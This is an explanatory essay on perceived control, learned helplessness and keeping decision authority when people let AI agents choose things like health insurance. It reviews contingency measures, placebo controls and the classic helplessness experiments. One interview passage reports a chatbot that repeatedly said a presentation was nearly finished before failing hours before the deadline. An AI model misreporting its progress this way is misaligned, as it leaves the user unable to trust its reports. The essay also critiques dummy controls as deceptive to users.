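# Perceived control, learned helplessness and keeping decision authority when delegating to AI

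## Delegation, control and who decides

Delegation means giving a task to another person or a system, with or without the power to make the choices in it. People have long delegated to brokers, assistants and relatives, and now also delegate to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can search the web, fill in forms and make payments. For example, a person in the United States who needs health insurance for next year might ask an agent to arrange it. The agent compares the available plans, picks one and fills in the application. It then sends the plan's name and monthly price to the person's phone, and buys the plan when the person taps "approve". It is unclear whether the person or the agent chose the plan.

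Many Americans already use AI to help them choose health insurance. In most states, the Affordable Care Act (ACA) marketplaces, where people buy their own coverage, take applications for 2027 from November 1 to January 15 (Appleby, 2026, *It's ACA open enrollment time*). Just before they opened, the insurance broker eHealth surveyed more than 1,000 Americans, and 48% said they had used an AI tool to review health insurance (Casolo, 2026, *Almost half of Americans use AI to review health plans*). Using AI to review plans delegates less than letting it buy one. The help is appealing because there are so many plans to compare. The average marketplace shopper could choose from 100 that season, with different costs and different access to doctors, according to Axios' *AI may make shopping for health insurance less painful* (2024). Reading them all at ten minutes each would take nearly seventeen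 hours.

### Four stages and one click

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided tasks like this into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. In the insurance case they look like this:

- Gathering information: the agent collects the plans on sale and their terms.
- Analysing it: the agent estimates what each plan would cost this person over a year, which involves a guess about doctor's visits and prescriptions.
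- Selecting an option: the agent weighs a lower monthly premium against a lower deductible (the amount a person pays for care each year before the insurer starts to pay) and settles on one plan.
- Carrying it out: the agent submits the application and pays.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They also warned that automation changes people's work rather than only reducing it. Here the person's job has changed from comparing plans to approving one.

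Suppose 100 plans are on sale. The agent manages to read 80, rejects 75 of those on estimated cost, compares the remaining five and shows the person one. It excluded some of the other 99 for good reasons, and perhaps some because a web page failed to load. The person makes the final click but took no part in gathering, analysing or selecting the plans, and can only accept or veto the one shown.

A veto is worth having, and it is the part of the decision that people guard. European consumers seem comfortable taking advice from AI, but most are not ready to give an agent control of their money, according to research described in Sandle's *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (2026). *AI Takes the First Step in Shopping* (2026), from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, describes the same division, in which AI starts the search and the consumer decides whether to buy. Yet the start of the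 search may considerably affect what people buy. PYMNTS reports that, over three months, people who went to an unfamiliar shop after consulting AI spent more than other AI users. This is only a correlation, since people who like trying new shops may spend more anyway. Still, someone who reviews only the final purchase would miss any influence AI had earlier in the search.

A person does not necessarily lose control with every stage they give up. Someone who tells the agent at the outset "low deductible, keep my current doctor, under $500 a month" may do none of the four stages and still get a plan that those instructions determined. Someone else can read all five finalists carefully, and the agent may still buy its own choice regardless. Knowing who performs a stage therefore doesn't show how much the result depends on the person, which has to be measured separately.

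### Measuring actual control

Actual control is the degree to which an outcome depends on what the person does. Psychologists who study learning measure it by contingency, the difference an action makes to the chance of an outcome:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

The vertical bar means "given", so the first term is the chance of the outcome when the person acts and the second is the chance when the person does not. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, a study of how people detect such relationships, treats this as the standard measure.

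ΔP can also measure a person's control over the agent's choice. Here the action is stating a preference for a low deductible, and the outcome is getting a plan that has one. Suppose 90 of 100 people who state the preference get such a plan. Of 100 similar people who say nothing about deductibles, 40 get one anyway, because many of the plans on sale have low deductibles. Then ΔP = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If the agent ignores the preference, 40 of 100 people in each group get a low deductible, and ΔP = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

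*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) explains that without the second probability, nobody can tell an action that causes an outcome from one that merely happens alongside it. When the two probabilities differ, the person has control and can make the outcome more likely by acting or by holding back. When they are equal for every available action, the person has no control. A negative ΔP is therefore also a kind of control. If asking for a low deductible cut the chance of getting one from 40% to 20%, ΔP would be −0.2, and a person who knew this could improve their chances by not asking. Control also comes in degrees, and *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* describes a range from complete independence of action and outcome to complete dependence, with a temperamental friend or an uncooperative coffee machine somewhere in between.

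ΔP doesn't measure whether people get what they want. If the company behind the agent decides that low deductibles are good for everybody, and the agent starts finding them for 90% of people whether or not they ask, ΔP drops from 0.5 to 0, even though nobody who wanted a low deductible is worse off. Experimenters create this situation on purpose and call it contingency degradation. Participants first learn that an action brings a reward, and then rewards also start to arrive without the action. An agent can therefore serve a person well and still leave them with no control, which will matter when they want something other than what the agent delivers by default.

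The measure also depends on which action and outcome one picks, so a user's control can only be stated for a particular outcome. For example, tapping "approve" has a ΔP of 1 for whether the agent buys a plan today, since the agent buys one if the user taps and doesn't otherwise. But the tap doesn't affect which plan the agent buys, because the screen offers only one. The same person may have a ΔP of 0.5 over the deductible and 0 over the choice of hospitals.

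ΔP can be calculated for some real systems. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's recommendation feed, includes an experiment with six devices cloned from one account that had been watching cooking videos. Two devices kept watching every cooking video, two signalled disinterest implicitly, and two signalled it explicitly. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching and 16% for those that signalled implicitly. If the outcome is "the next video is not about cooking", then ΔP = 0.84 − 0.695 = 0.145, which means implicit signalling removed about one cooking video in every seven videos shown. The audit reports the same gap as a 47.5% decrease, which is correct but suggests much more control.

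Because the cloned accounts started out alike, the auditors could attribute the difference to what each account did next. A simple comparison of ordinary insurance buyers could mistake an effect of geography for an effect of their requests, since those who ask for low deductibles may happen to live where such plans are common. An individual buyer also applies only once, sees one plan and never learns what would have come up had they said something else. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* explains that researchers almost never know a person's actual control outside the laboratory, because they need to count how often the outcome does and doesn't occur, both when the person acts and when they don't.

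People can use this information when they have it. *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits* describes an experiment by Shanks and Dickinson in which pressing a button produced an outcome with probability 0.85 in every group, while the chance of the same outcome without a press differed between groups. Participants' ratings of control varied with the difference between the two probabilities, so they were taking into account how often the outcome occurred without a press. They completed only four judgement trials, which is very few by current standards. They could also refrain from pressing and watch what happened, whereas the insurance buyer can't do this and has to rely on something else.

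### Actual and perceived control

Perceived control is a person's belief about how much outcomes depend on their own actions, and people can overestimate or underestimate it. YouTube's controls for unwanted recommendations are good examples, partly because the evidence about them conflicts.

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) ran simulated users that watched 40 videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of recommendations on it. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of such recommendations from the homepage on average. But 44% of the 300 American adult YouTube users they surveyed did not know the button existed. Those who did know it rated it less effective than "Don't recommend channel", the reverse of what the simulation found. Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, a field study with 22,722 participants, was much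 more pessimistic about the controls, concluding that people are right to feel that they do not change their recommendations.

Both findings can be true because the two groups used the controls differently. Mozilla's participants pressed a button on whatever they disliked, and some may have gone on watching similar videos afterwards, as Liu and colleagues point out. The simulated users stuck to one topic and one strategy, but even they had little effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. So a "Not interested" button may give a consistent user a lot of control over the homepage and very little elsewhere, at least as YouTube worked in 2022.

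Putting actual and perceived control together gives four situations:

| | The person believes the action matters | The person does not believe it, or does not know of the action |
|---|---|---|
| **The action matters** (ΔP clearly above 0) | Someone asks a chatbot to shorten a letter and gets a shorter letter | A YouTube user has never noticed "Not interested", which would clear most of an unwanted topic from the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
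| **The action does not matter** (ΔP at or near 0) | Someone asks an insurance agent for a low deductible; the agent ignores the request but happens to pick such a plan, and the person credits the request | A YouTube user presses the buttons, sees the same kind of video return and concludes that they do nothing (Mozilla) |

People don't use control they don't know they have. When they believe they have control but don't, the mismatch is harder to notice, because nothing may ever visibly go wrong. If an agent ignores the deductible, 40% of the people who ask will still get exactly what they asked for, and it will seem to them that their request determined the result.

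Designers also have a reason to produce the belief. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, quote a well-known rule of interface design and give the reason behind it: people "strongly desire the sense that they are in charge" when they use a computer. An "approve" button can satisfy that desire whether or not anything of substance depends on it. (People value control for its own sake too, and will even pay to keep a choice.)

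### Other terms for what a person can keep or lose

Learned helplessness is the passivity and poor learning that follow uncontrollable events and persist in a new situation where control is possible. The term would describe someone who spent years on forms that led nowhere and then didn't try one that worked, but not someone who hands over the forms because they would rather spend the time on other things.

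Sense of agency is the experience of having caused an event through one's own action. A person who taps "approve" on a purchase and sees a confirmation a second later may have a full sense of agency, even though they only caused the purchase to happen and determined nothing else about it.

"Autonomy" has different meanings in psychology and engineering. In self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, it means acting with a sense of willingness and endorsement, which is compatible with relying on others. Engineers apply the word to the machine. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses it for an agent's ability to operate without human intervention or guidance. Here "autonomy" on its own always refers to the person. More autonomy for the machine does not automatically mean less for the person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the role left to the user. At its lowest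 level, the user is an operator who is in charge throughout, and the agent helps on request and leaves decisions of preference to the user. An AI agent handling insurance at that level would have to stop and ask whether the person prefers a lower premium or a lower deductible. The agent in the example is well above that level.

A handoff is a point at which a task or choice passes between the person and the AI system, in either direction, such as the message asking for approval. The default is what happens if the person makes no choice, for instance if they never open that message. Deferral is adopting the option an AI system favours, whether from persuasion, trust or inattention. For example, a person may go along with an agent that favours a low premium over a low deductible, and there may be no fact that makes this a mistake. Overreliance is narrower because it means accepting AI output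 that is wrong, so it can be scored only where there is a right answer. An example is accepting an agent's incorrect report that a plan covers a certain drug.

Decision authority is the power to make a choice using one's own judgment, with real options, enough understanding, and an effect on what happens. ΔP measures only the effect. If a person asks for a low deductible because the phrase sounded thrifty, without knowing what a deductible is, their ΔP is 0.5 even though they have not exercised much judgment. Someone who understands every plan on the market but is shown only one lacks real options.

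Two questions remain about the person with the phone. The first is what would preserve their decision authority while the agent does the work. The second is how anyone could tell whether they still had it, since the person sees one plan and one button, and the company running the agent records the same tap on "approve" either way.

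## Perceived control and why people pay to keep a choice

Perceived control combines two beliefs. Thompson and Schlehofer's *Perceived Control*, a guide for researchers who study health behaviour, defines locus of control as the belief that people's actions determine what they get, and self-efficacy as the belief that one has the skill to take those actions. To feel in control of which plan the AI agent buys, a person has to believe that instructions affect its choice and that they can give the right instructions.

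Julian Rotter's 1966 questionnaire made locus of control famous. People with an internal locus think that results follow from what they do, while people with an external locus credit luck, fate or someone powerful. Rotter measured a general outlook on life, which is a poor guide to what someone believes about a particular insurance agent. Self-efficacy is more specific. *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency* (Bandura, 1982) defines it as a judgment of how well one can carry out the actions a situation calls for. Bandura separated it from beliefs about outcomes because people may give up either because they doubt their ability or because they expect their actions to have no effect, and the remedies differ. A buyer who can't make sense of deductibles needs someone to explain them, but one who understands them and expects the agent to ignore requests needs a better agent.

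Skinner (1996), in *A guide to constructs of control*, sorted more than 100 such terms by asking which parts of the chain from agents through means to ends each one describes. The "agent" here is the person, the means is what they do, and the end is what they get:

- Agent to means: "I can tell the AI what I want from a plan." This is self-efficacy.
- Means to ends: "Telling the AI what you want gets you that kind of plan." This is close to locus of control.
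- Agent to ends: "I can get the kind of plan I want." This is perceived control.

Skinner classed choice as a possible source of perceived control rather than a form of it. A list of options can therefore make people feel in control even if the options don't differ in any way that matters to them.

### How the belief goes wrong

Ellen Langer gave the best-known demonstration in *The Illusion of Control* (1975). Office workers paid $1 for a lottery ticket. Some picked their own, and the seller handed one to the others. When the seller later asked what they would take for the ticket, those who had picked wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Langer argued that people treat a game of chance as a game of skill when it has features of one, such as choice, practice or competition. The asking price is indirect evidence, because people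 also grow attached to things they have picked and may want more money for a ticket without thinking it more likely to win.

In a 1979 study by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, students chose on each trial whether to press a button, and a green light then came on or stayed off. Afterwards they estimated, from 0 to 100, how much control they had over the light. Their estimates were fairly accurate when pressing made a difference. When it made none (ΔP was zero), students without symptoms of depression thought they had a good deal of control if the light came on in 75% of trials, but not if it came on in 25%. When these students did have some control but lost money, they underestimated it.

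The study became famous for another finding, that depressed students did not fall for the illusion. But when Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) ran a larger preregistered version, they found no relation between depressive symptoms and illusory control. The evidence for the effect of frequent success is stronger. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (Ly, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists the rate of success as a separate source of perceived control, alongside having a choice and having real influence. A good agent succeeds often, so many people will probably feel in control of it even if their instructions have no effect on it.

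### What believing in control does

In the late 1960s David Glass and Jerome Singer played loud, unpredictable bursts of noise to volunteers working on simple tasks. They gave some volunteers a button, told them it would stop the noise, and said they would prefer them not to use it. Almost nobody pressed it, so both groups heard the same noise. Afterwards, in quiet, the volunteers with the button persisted longer at insoluble puzzles and missed fewer errors when proofreading. Bandura concluded that people in such cases are calmed by knowing that they could cope, rather than by anything they do.

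A more recent stress experiment, *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, found something similar without leading participants to believe they had control. Of the participants who had no control over the unpleasant stimulation, 47.5% came to perceive some, and they had milder emotional reactions to it. The direction of cause is less clear here, because being less upset may lead people to judge that they are coping. Glass and Singer's experiments don't have this problem, because the experimenters decided who got the button.

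Langer and Judith Rodin tested the idea in a Connecticut nursing home in 1976. The home's administrator told the residents of one floor that they were responsible for their own lives there, let each choose a plant to look after, and let them pick which night to see a film. He told residents of another floor that the staff were responsible for them. They also got plants, but the nurses watered them, and the staff assigned their film night. Three weeks later, ratings by nurses and others showed improvement in 93% of the first group and 21% of the second.

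The follow-up is more famous, but its evidence is much weaker. After 18 months, 7 of the 47 residents in the responsibility group had died, against 13 of 44 in the comparison group. Rodin and Langer reported the difference as statistically significant in 1977, but published a correction in 1978 because they had miscalculated the test, and the corrected result was only marginally significant. Accounts that say a houseplant halved the death rate usually miss this correction. A standard two-sided test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.09, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time if the treatment did nothing. That test overstates the evidence because it treats the 91 residents as independent, when the study compared two floors and any other difference between the floors could have contributed.

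The nursing home study also can't separate the effect of feeling in control from the effect of having control, because the residents really did choose their plants and film nights. In another study, Richard Schulz let some nursing home residents decide when student visitors would come, and they did better than others while the visits lasted. The residents lost that control when the visits ended. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa later followed up, those residents had declined more than the ones who had never had a say.

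### The price of a choice

*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) tested whether people value control only for its results, in which case they would give it up whenever someone else could get better ones. The study used a deliberately dull task. On each round, participants saw two coloured shapes and tried to pick the better one. The right shape earned them £10 on gain rounds and saved them from losing £10 on loss rounds, while the wrong shape earned nothing or lost them the £10. No rule connected the shapes to the money, so participants were right half the time on average, and choosing for themselves earned them an average of £5 per gain round.

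After 120 rounds of this, participants could hand each new pair of shapes to a computer algorithm. The screen showed the accuracy and fee of that round's algorithm. On half the rounds, delegating paid more on average even after the fee, so someone who cared only about money would have delegated half the time. The 50 participants delegated on 29% of rounds. On gain rounds, they kept 47% of the choices they should have delegated to earn the most, and delegated only 5% of those they should have kept.

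To put a price on this, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues worked out how much the algorithm's choice had to be worth before each participant was as likely to delegate as not. On gain rounds the average was £8.15. Since a participant's own choice was worth £5, the average participant would forgo an extra £3.15, called the control premium, to keep choosing. On loss rounds the premium was £4.18. Participants actually gave up less, about £0.70 a round, because most offers were either bad enough to refuse or good enough to take.

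Overconfidence explained about 65 pence of the premium for both gains and losses, which was less than half of it. Nobody had told the participants that the shapes were random, so anyone who thought they had spotted a pattern had a good reason not to delegate. At the end, the experimenters asked participants how often they thought they had picked correctly. The average answer was 57%, a little above the true 50%. Using each person's own estimate instead of the true figure reduced the premium to £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. The analysis also adjusted for how much each person disliked risk and losses, based on their choices in a separate gambling task.

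This is good evidence, but participants gave only one estimate of their accuracy for the whole study, even though they saw the shapes before deciding whether to delegate. Someone who felt sure about one pair and unsure about the rest would sensibly keep that pair, and an average of 57% wouldn't show that confidence. This could explain some of the remaining premium, but probably not why people kept nearly half the rounds they should have delegated.

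Participants seem to have known they were paying for control. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues infer this because participants' estimates of how well they had delegated matched, on average, how well they really had. But nobody asked participants whether they had been turning down money. Distaste for computers alone does not explain the premium, because people also favored themselves over a human partner in an earlier experiment by Owens and colleagues, which the paper describes. In that experiment, people could bet either on themselves or on their partner to answer a quiz question. They should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, given their own beliefs about who would get it right, but they did so 65% of the time. They gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings.

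*Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Szrek and Baron in which people would pay more for an insurance policy they had chosen than for an identical one assigned by their employer.

### When people would rather not choose

Picking between two shapes is quick and requires no knowledge, but many real choices are hard, and people can make them badly. DeCaro and colleagues had 77 students draw cards for money from four decks under two automated managers. One let the students choose their own cards, and the other dictated every card. In the easy version, students only had to find the best deck, and 85% preferred the manager that let them choose. In the hard version, they had to discover a sequence of nine draws, which was too difficult for most of them. Choosing for themselves meant losing money, while the dictating manager did moderately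 well, and 56% preferred the dictating manager. The change in preference was associated with how capable and how financially secure the students felt.

The premium people will pay to keep a choice has a limit. In an earlier version of the experiment, 64% of participants would take a dollar less to work under the manager who let them choose. When choosing paid $1 and obeying paid $9, 93% preferred to obey. People also give up control to avoid pain. In a 1980 study by Miller that DeCaro and colleagues describe, participants could prevent electric shocks by reacting quickly. They kept control if they thought they were fast enough, and otherwise gave it to a faster partner.

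None of this contradicts the control premium, since people will give up only so much to keep a choice. But it suggests that they value some parts of a decision more than others. Choosing among 100 insurance plans is closer to the nine-card sequence than to the two shapes. A person may be glad to delegate the reading and comparison while keeping the final choice from a shortlist. Some people sometimes don't want to make the final choice either. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues concede that delegation may have a value of its own when a choice is unpleasant or when people don't want to be responsible for the result.

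### Advisors, coaches and delegates

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2018 that giving people even slight control over an algorithm could change whether they used it. Their participants predicted students' scores on a standardised test and could base their pay on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, and about three-quarters did when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles. Limiting the adjustment to two percentiles made little difference to how many chose the model. Because the model was more accurate than the participants, being able to adjust its forecasts left them with better forecasts than they would have made alone.

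That work predates language models, and a test-score forecast is a single number with a right answer. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied AI help in bargaining, where one person's decisions affect what others can get. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with each chip worth different amounts to different players. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one game, an Advisor proposed a move, which the player could accept or change. In another, a Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. In the third, a Delegate made the move itself, which the player could not veto. On every turn, players could also choose to act without the AI.

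When asked which they would want next time, 44% of participants picked the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted no AI. One participant liked the Advisor because "I still have full control". Another preferred the Delegate because they wanted someone else to decide.

The evidence that people gave up gains by preferring the Advisor is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Groups with access to the Delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more of the largest possible gain than groups without AI in an earlier study, while the other two kinds of help made almost no difference. But the Delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons (adjusted p = 0.10).

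Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter", meaning that people weakened the AI's good ideas. This did happen to some extent. Players changed 29% of the offers they asked the Advisor for, more often making the trade smaller than larger, and only 31% of those who consulted the Coach about an offer then changed it. But accepted offers from the AI were nearly as valuable in Advisor games as in Delegate games, and about as numerous. The big difference was in the offers people wrote without AI, which were worth more in Delegate games. Zhu and colleagues think the Delegate's offers may have raised the standard for everybody, but they acknowledge that stronger bargainers may have chosen to play those games by hand. The time limit also favoured the Delegate, because players had 60 seconds a turn and the model used about ten of them, leaving less time to review advice.

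Another reason not to read the 44% as a control premium is that Zhu and colleagues deliberately didn't tell players how good the AI was, and it is prudent to want to check the work of an assistant of unknown quality. In the shapes experiment, by contrast, participants could see how good the algorithm was and turned it down anyway. A fair test would show people the Delegate's record before asking them again.

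Outside the laboratory, heavy users of AI often say it gives them more control over their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. The researchers collected video diaries in 2025, then interviewed participants in their homes and offices for about two hours each. Participants most often said that AI had made them more able to shape their lives as they wished. The father of an autistic child said he could now judge clinicians' expertise and no longer felt out of control. A flight attendant said AI had helped her become a DJ.

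Beacock and colleagues use "perceived agency" to mean a lasting sense of what one is capable of. This is broader than the momentary feeling of causing an event, and it is related to self-efficacy. Bad experiences did little to weaken it. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt that over time it had brought her much closer to her potential.

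This is not evidence that chatbots increase control. The study recruited daily users, which left out people who had tried AI and found it useless. Google funded the work and employs several of the researchers. The researchers say that some of the gains may be illusory, or may be boosts to confidence without new skills or material benefits, and some of their interviews suggest this. One woman who already doubted herself got stuck having ChatGPT revise her work emails again and again, convinced that whatever it wrote was better than what she could write. The participants also mostly used chatbots for advice and drafts, before agents that act on their own were widespread, so these results are weak evidence of how people feel after an agent has, for example, chosen their insurance.

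### Controls that change nothing

Haidt and Rodin noticed an assumption throughout the research that Skinner catalogued, namely that what really matters is what people believe about control. If that were right, designers could make people feel in control without giving them any. An insurance agent might show a slider running from "lower premium" to "lower deductible" that has no effect on which plan people get. They would move it and feel consulted. A control like this is often called a placebo. Pedestrians in New York, for example, have long pressed crossing buttons that stopped working when computers took over the traffic signals.

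The case for placebo controls is better than it sounds. Glass and Singer's volunteers did better because they had a button, which they never pressed, so a dummy button would have worked equally well. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested dummy controls directly in *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings* (2018). People were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had settings for what to show, whether or not the settings worked. The argument is that if a plan is equally good either way, having the slider makes the person happier and leaves nobody worse off.

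The comfort may not last once the person has to put in effort. Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi (2017), in *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice*, had students play a video game in which they charged a weapon by tapping a key, and some weapons needed more taps than others. A real choice was between an easy weapon and a hard one, and an illusory choice was between two weapons of the same difficulty. Illusory choice alone did little for motivation. It helped only in a game that also offered real choices, apparently because players came to associate the two. A placebo control may therefore depend on the working controls around it, and each added placebo would reduce people's trust in the controls.

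The more serious objection is that a placebo control deceives people about something they may need. Glass and Singer's button would have been a cruel trick on anyone who couldn't bear the noise and pressed it. The insurance buyer who has set the slider to "lower deductible" has a reason to stop checking the deductible, and may find out in hospital that the setting did nothing. False beliefs about control are associated with worse decisions in other areas too. Thompson and Schlehofer cite research in which people prone to illusions of control relied more on ineffective ways of protecting themselves from HIV. Those studies are correlational, but the mechanism is easy to see, since someone who thinks they have dealt with a risk won't look for another way to deal with it. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people often blamed themselves when the feed didn't do what they expected, even if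 the settings were random, and a company whose customers react this way to dummy controls has little reason to fix anything.

Even if the agent picks good plans, which defenders could say makes the slider harmless, the company is asking for trust without saying so, and customers can't decide whether it deserves it. Most people who moved the slider would object if they learned it was disconnected, and they would lose the comfort it gave them. That comfort is hard to call a benefit to users, because it depends on keeping them from finding out.

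Reassuring people doesn't require deceiving them, either. Working controls that people rarely use can reassure them just as well, as a real stop button would have done in the noise experiments. The controls can also be small. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were content with a two-percentile adjustment, which changed the forecast slightly, and they knew its exact limit. Where real control is impossible, as with a painful medical procedure that can't be interrupted, a doctor can at least tell the patient what will happen and when. The insurance company can offer real control by connecting the slider, or it can remove the slider and tell customers that the agent decides.

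## Learned helplessness in experiments and theory

A disconnected slider makes people believe they have control when they don't. People can also make the opposite mistake and do nothing when acting would help. The best-known explanation of this is learned helplessness, which was discovered by accident. In the 1960s Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, taught dogs to associate a tone with an electric shock. They then put the dogs in a box where jumping a barrier would stop the shock. Other dogs easily learned to jump, but Baratta and colleagues recount that most of the dogs trained with the tone never did.

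Overmier and Martin Seligman left out the tone in a 1967 study and got the same result. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes the usual procedure. The experimenters strapped a dog into a hammock and gave it 64 five-second shocks at random times. The dog could neither prevent nor stop them. A day later they moved it to a "shuttle box", two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. A light dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock began. Jumping the barrier in those ten seconds prevented the shock, and jumping later ended it. A typical dog ran around frantically for about 30 seconds, then lay down and whined until the shock stopped by itself. After a few trials it hardly struggled.

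Between 1965 and 1969 the researchers studied about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shocks. About two-thirds never learned to escape, and the rest behaved normally. The dogs that failed were physically able to jump the barrier. They sometimes crossed it between trials, and they often jumped over it to get out when an experimenter opened a door on the far side at the end of a session.

### The three-group design

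The shocks might have caused this failure by exhausting the dogs or dulling their reaction to pain. Alternatively, the cause might have been that nothing the dogs did had made any difference. Seligman and Steven Maier separated these explanations in 1967 with three groups of eight dogs:

- In the escape group, a dog in the hammock could stop each shock by pressing a panel with its nose.
- In the yoked group, each dog had a partner in the escape group and got the same shocks at the same times. They ended when the partner pressed its panel, and the yoked dog's own presses did nothing.
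- The third group got no shocks in the hammock.

A day later, all 24 dogs went into the shuttle box, where they could escape shock by jumping. The escape group and the unshocked group readily learned to jump, but six of the eight yoked dogs failed completely to escape.

The yoked group separates the effect of lacking control from the effect of being shocked. A yoked dog differs from an unshocked dog in both respects, but from its partner only in lacking control, because both dogs felt the same shocks for the same length of time. The partner could change when the shock ended by pressing the panel, while for the yoked dog ΔP was zero whatever it did. Exhaustion or dulled pain would have affected both dogs equally.

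This reasoning requires the groups to be alike at the start. In a well-known 1958 experiment, the experimenters first gave eight monkeys a bar that prevented shocks when pressed. They chose the four that started pressing soonest, which may have been the most excitable, as the "executives" that would have control. These four developed ulcers and died, while their four yoked partners did not, which made control seem harmful. When Jay Weiss later assigned rats to the groups at random, the rats with control had fewer and milder ulcers.

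Earlier experience of control protected the dogs. Seligman and Maier gave some of them ten trials in the shuttle box before the inescapable shocks, and these dogs still escaped normally, an effect the researchers called immunisation. In a later study, experimenters removed the barrier and used leashes to pull three persistently passive dogs from side to side, which ended the shock. After 20, 35 and 50 pulls respectively, the dogs began to cross by themselves, and they continued after the barrier was replaced.

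Dogs tested 48 hours after a single session of inescapable shock behaved normally, although several sessions could make the passivity last at least a week. Rats were harder to affect. After inescapable shock, they escaped as well as other rats when one lever press was enough, and failed only when the task was harder, such as pressing the lever three times.

### Noise and anagrams

In 1974 Donald Hiroto ran a version with college students, using loud noise instead of shocks. One group could stop the noise by pressing a button four times, a second heard noise that their presses didn't affect, and a third heard none. Everyone then used a device that stopped the noise when they slid a knob from one side to the other. The first and third groups learned this quickly, but the typical student from the second group sat and listened. Students with an external locus of control became helpless more easily.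 In all three groups, students did worse if Hiroto had told them the second task was a matter of chance.

Both of Hiroto's tasks involved stopping a noise, so the students might have learned only that noise in this laboratory doesn't stop. *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man* (Hiroto and Seligman, 1975) used four small experiments, with 96 students in all, to test whether the effect carries over to a different kind of task. The uncontrollable experience was either inescapable noise or unsolvable puzzles, and the later test was either escaping noise or solving anagrams. Helplessness appeared in all four combinations, though not on every measure. For example, students who had heard inescapable noise left more anagrams unsolved than other students did, but they weren't reliably slower to notice that every anagram was scrambled in the same order. With only eight students in each group,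 the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In the noise experiments, a comparison group of students heard the same tones and couldn't stop them either, but they were told just to sit and listen. They later did about as well as the students who had had control. The students who became passive had been told that they could do something to stop the noise, and a red light after every trial showed that they had failed to find it. So in people, at least, helplessness seems to come from trying and failing, and living through something uncontrollable may not be enough to cause it.

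### The original theory and its 1978 revision

Maier and Seligman originally proposed that an animal exposed to events it cannot influence comes to expect that its actions will continue to have no effect, and that this expectation changes its behaviour. The expectation removes a reason to try. It also makes later success harder to learn from, because the animal has already seen many of its actions coincide with the end of a shock by chance. About a third of the helpless dogs jumped the barrier and escaped once after a few trials but then went back to taking the shock, whereas an untreated dog needed only one success to learn to escape. Some human participants reported the same expectation. In a 1971 study by Thornton and Jacobs, 60% of students who had sat passively through avoidable shocks said they had no control, so there was no point in trying.

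A student in Hiroto's noise experiment might have decided that nobody could stop the noise, or that others could but he was too stupid to. The theory didn't distinguish between these cases. In *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978) called the first universal helplessness and the second personal helplessness. They illustrated universal helplessness with a father who tries everything to save a child with incurable leukaemia and finally gives up, and personal helplessness with a student who studies endlessly, hires tutors, fails anyway and decides that he is stupid.

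Abramson and colleagues proposed that people who find they have no control ask themselves why, and that the answer determines what happens next. They sorted the answers along three dimensions. Suppose a health insurer rejects every claim a customer sends in:

- Internal or external: "I'm hopeless at forms" is internal, and "they reject everybody" is external. What matters is whether people think that others like them would have done better. Internal explanations lower self-esteem.
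- Stable or unstable: "They will always do this" is stable, and "their system was down this month" is unstable. Stable explanations make helplessness last.
- Global or specific: "No company ever listens to me" is global, and "this insurer is bad at dental claims" is specific. Global explanations spread helplessness to other parts of life.

The revision could therefore explain why the same experience leaves one customer avoiding a single insurer and another unwilling to deal with any paperwork. It also had experimental support. In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, students without depression did worse on anagrams after unsolvable problems. Depressed students did much better when they blamed their failure on the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence. The study concluded that failure seems to make people helpless only when it lowers their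 belief in their own competence. That fits personal helplessness well, but it also raises the possibility that many experiments on people measured lost confidence more than what participants had learned about contingency.

### The reversal

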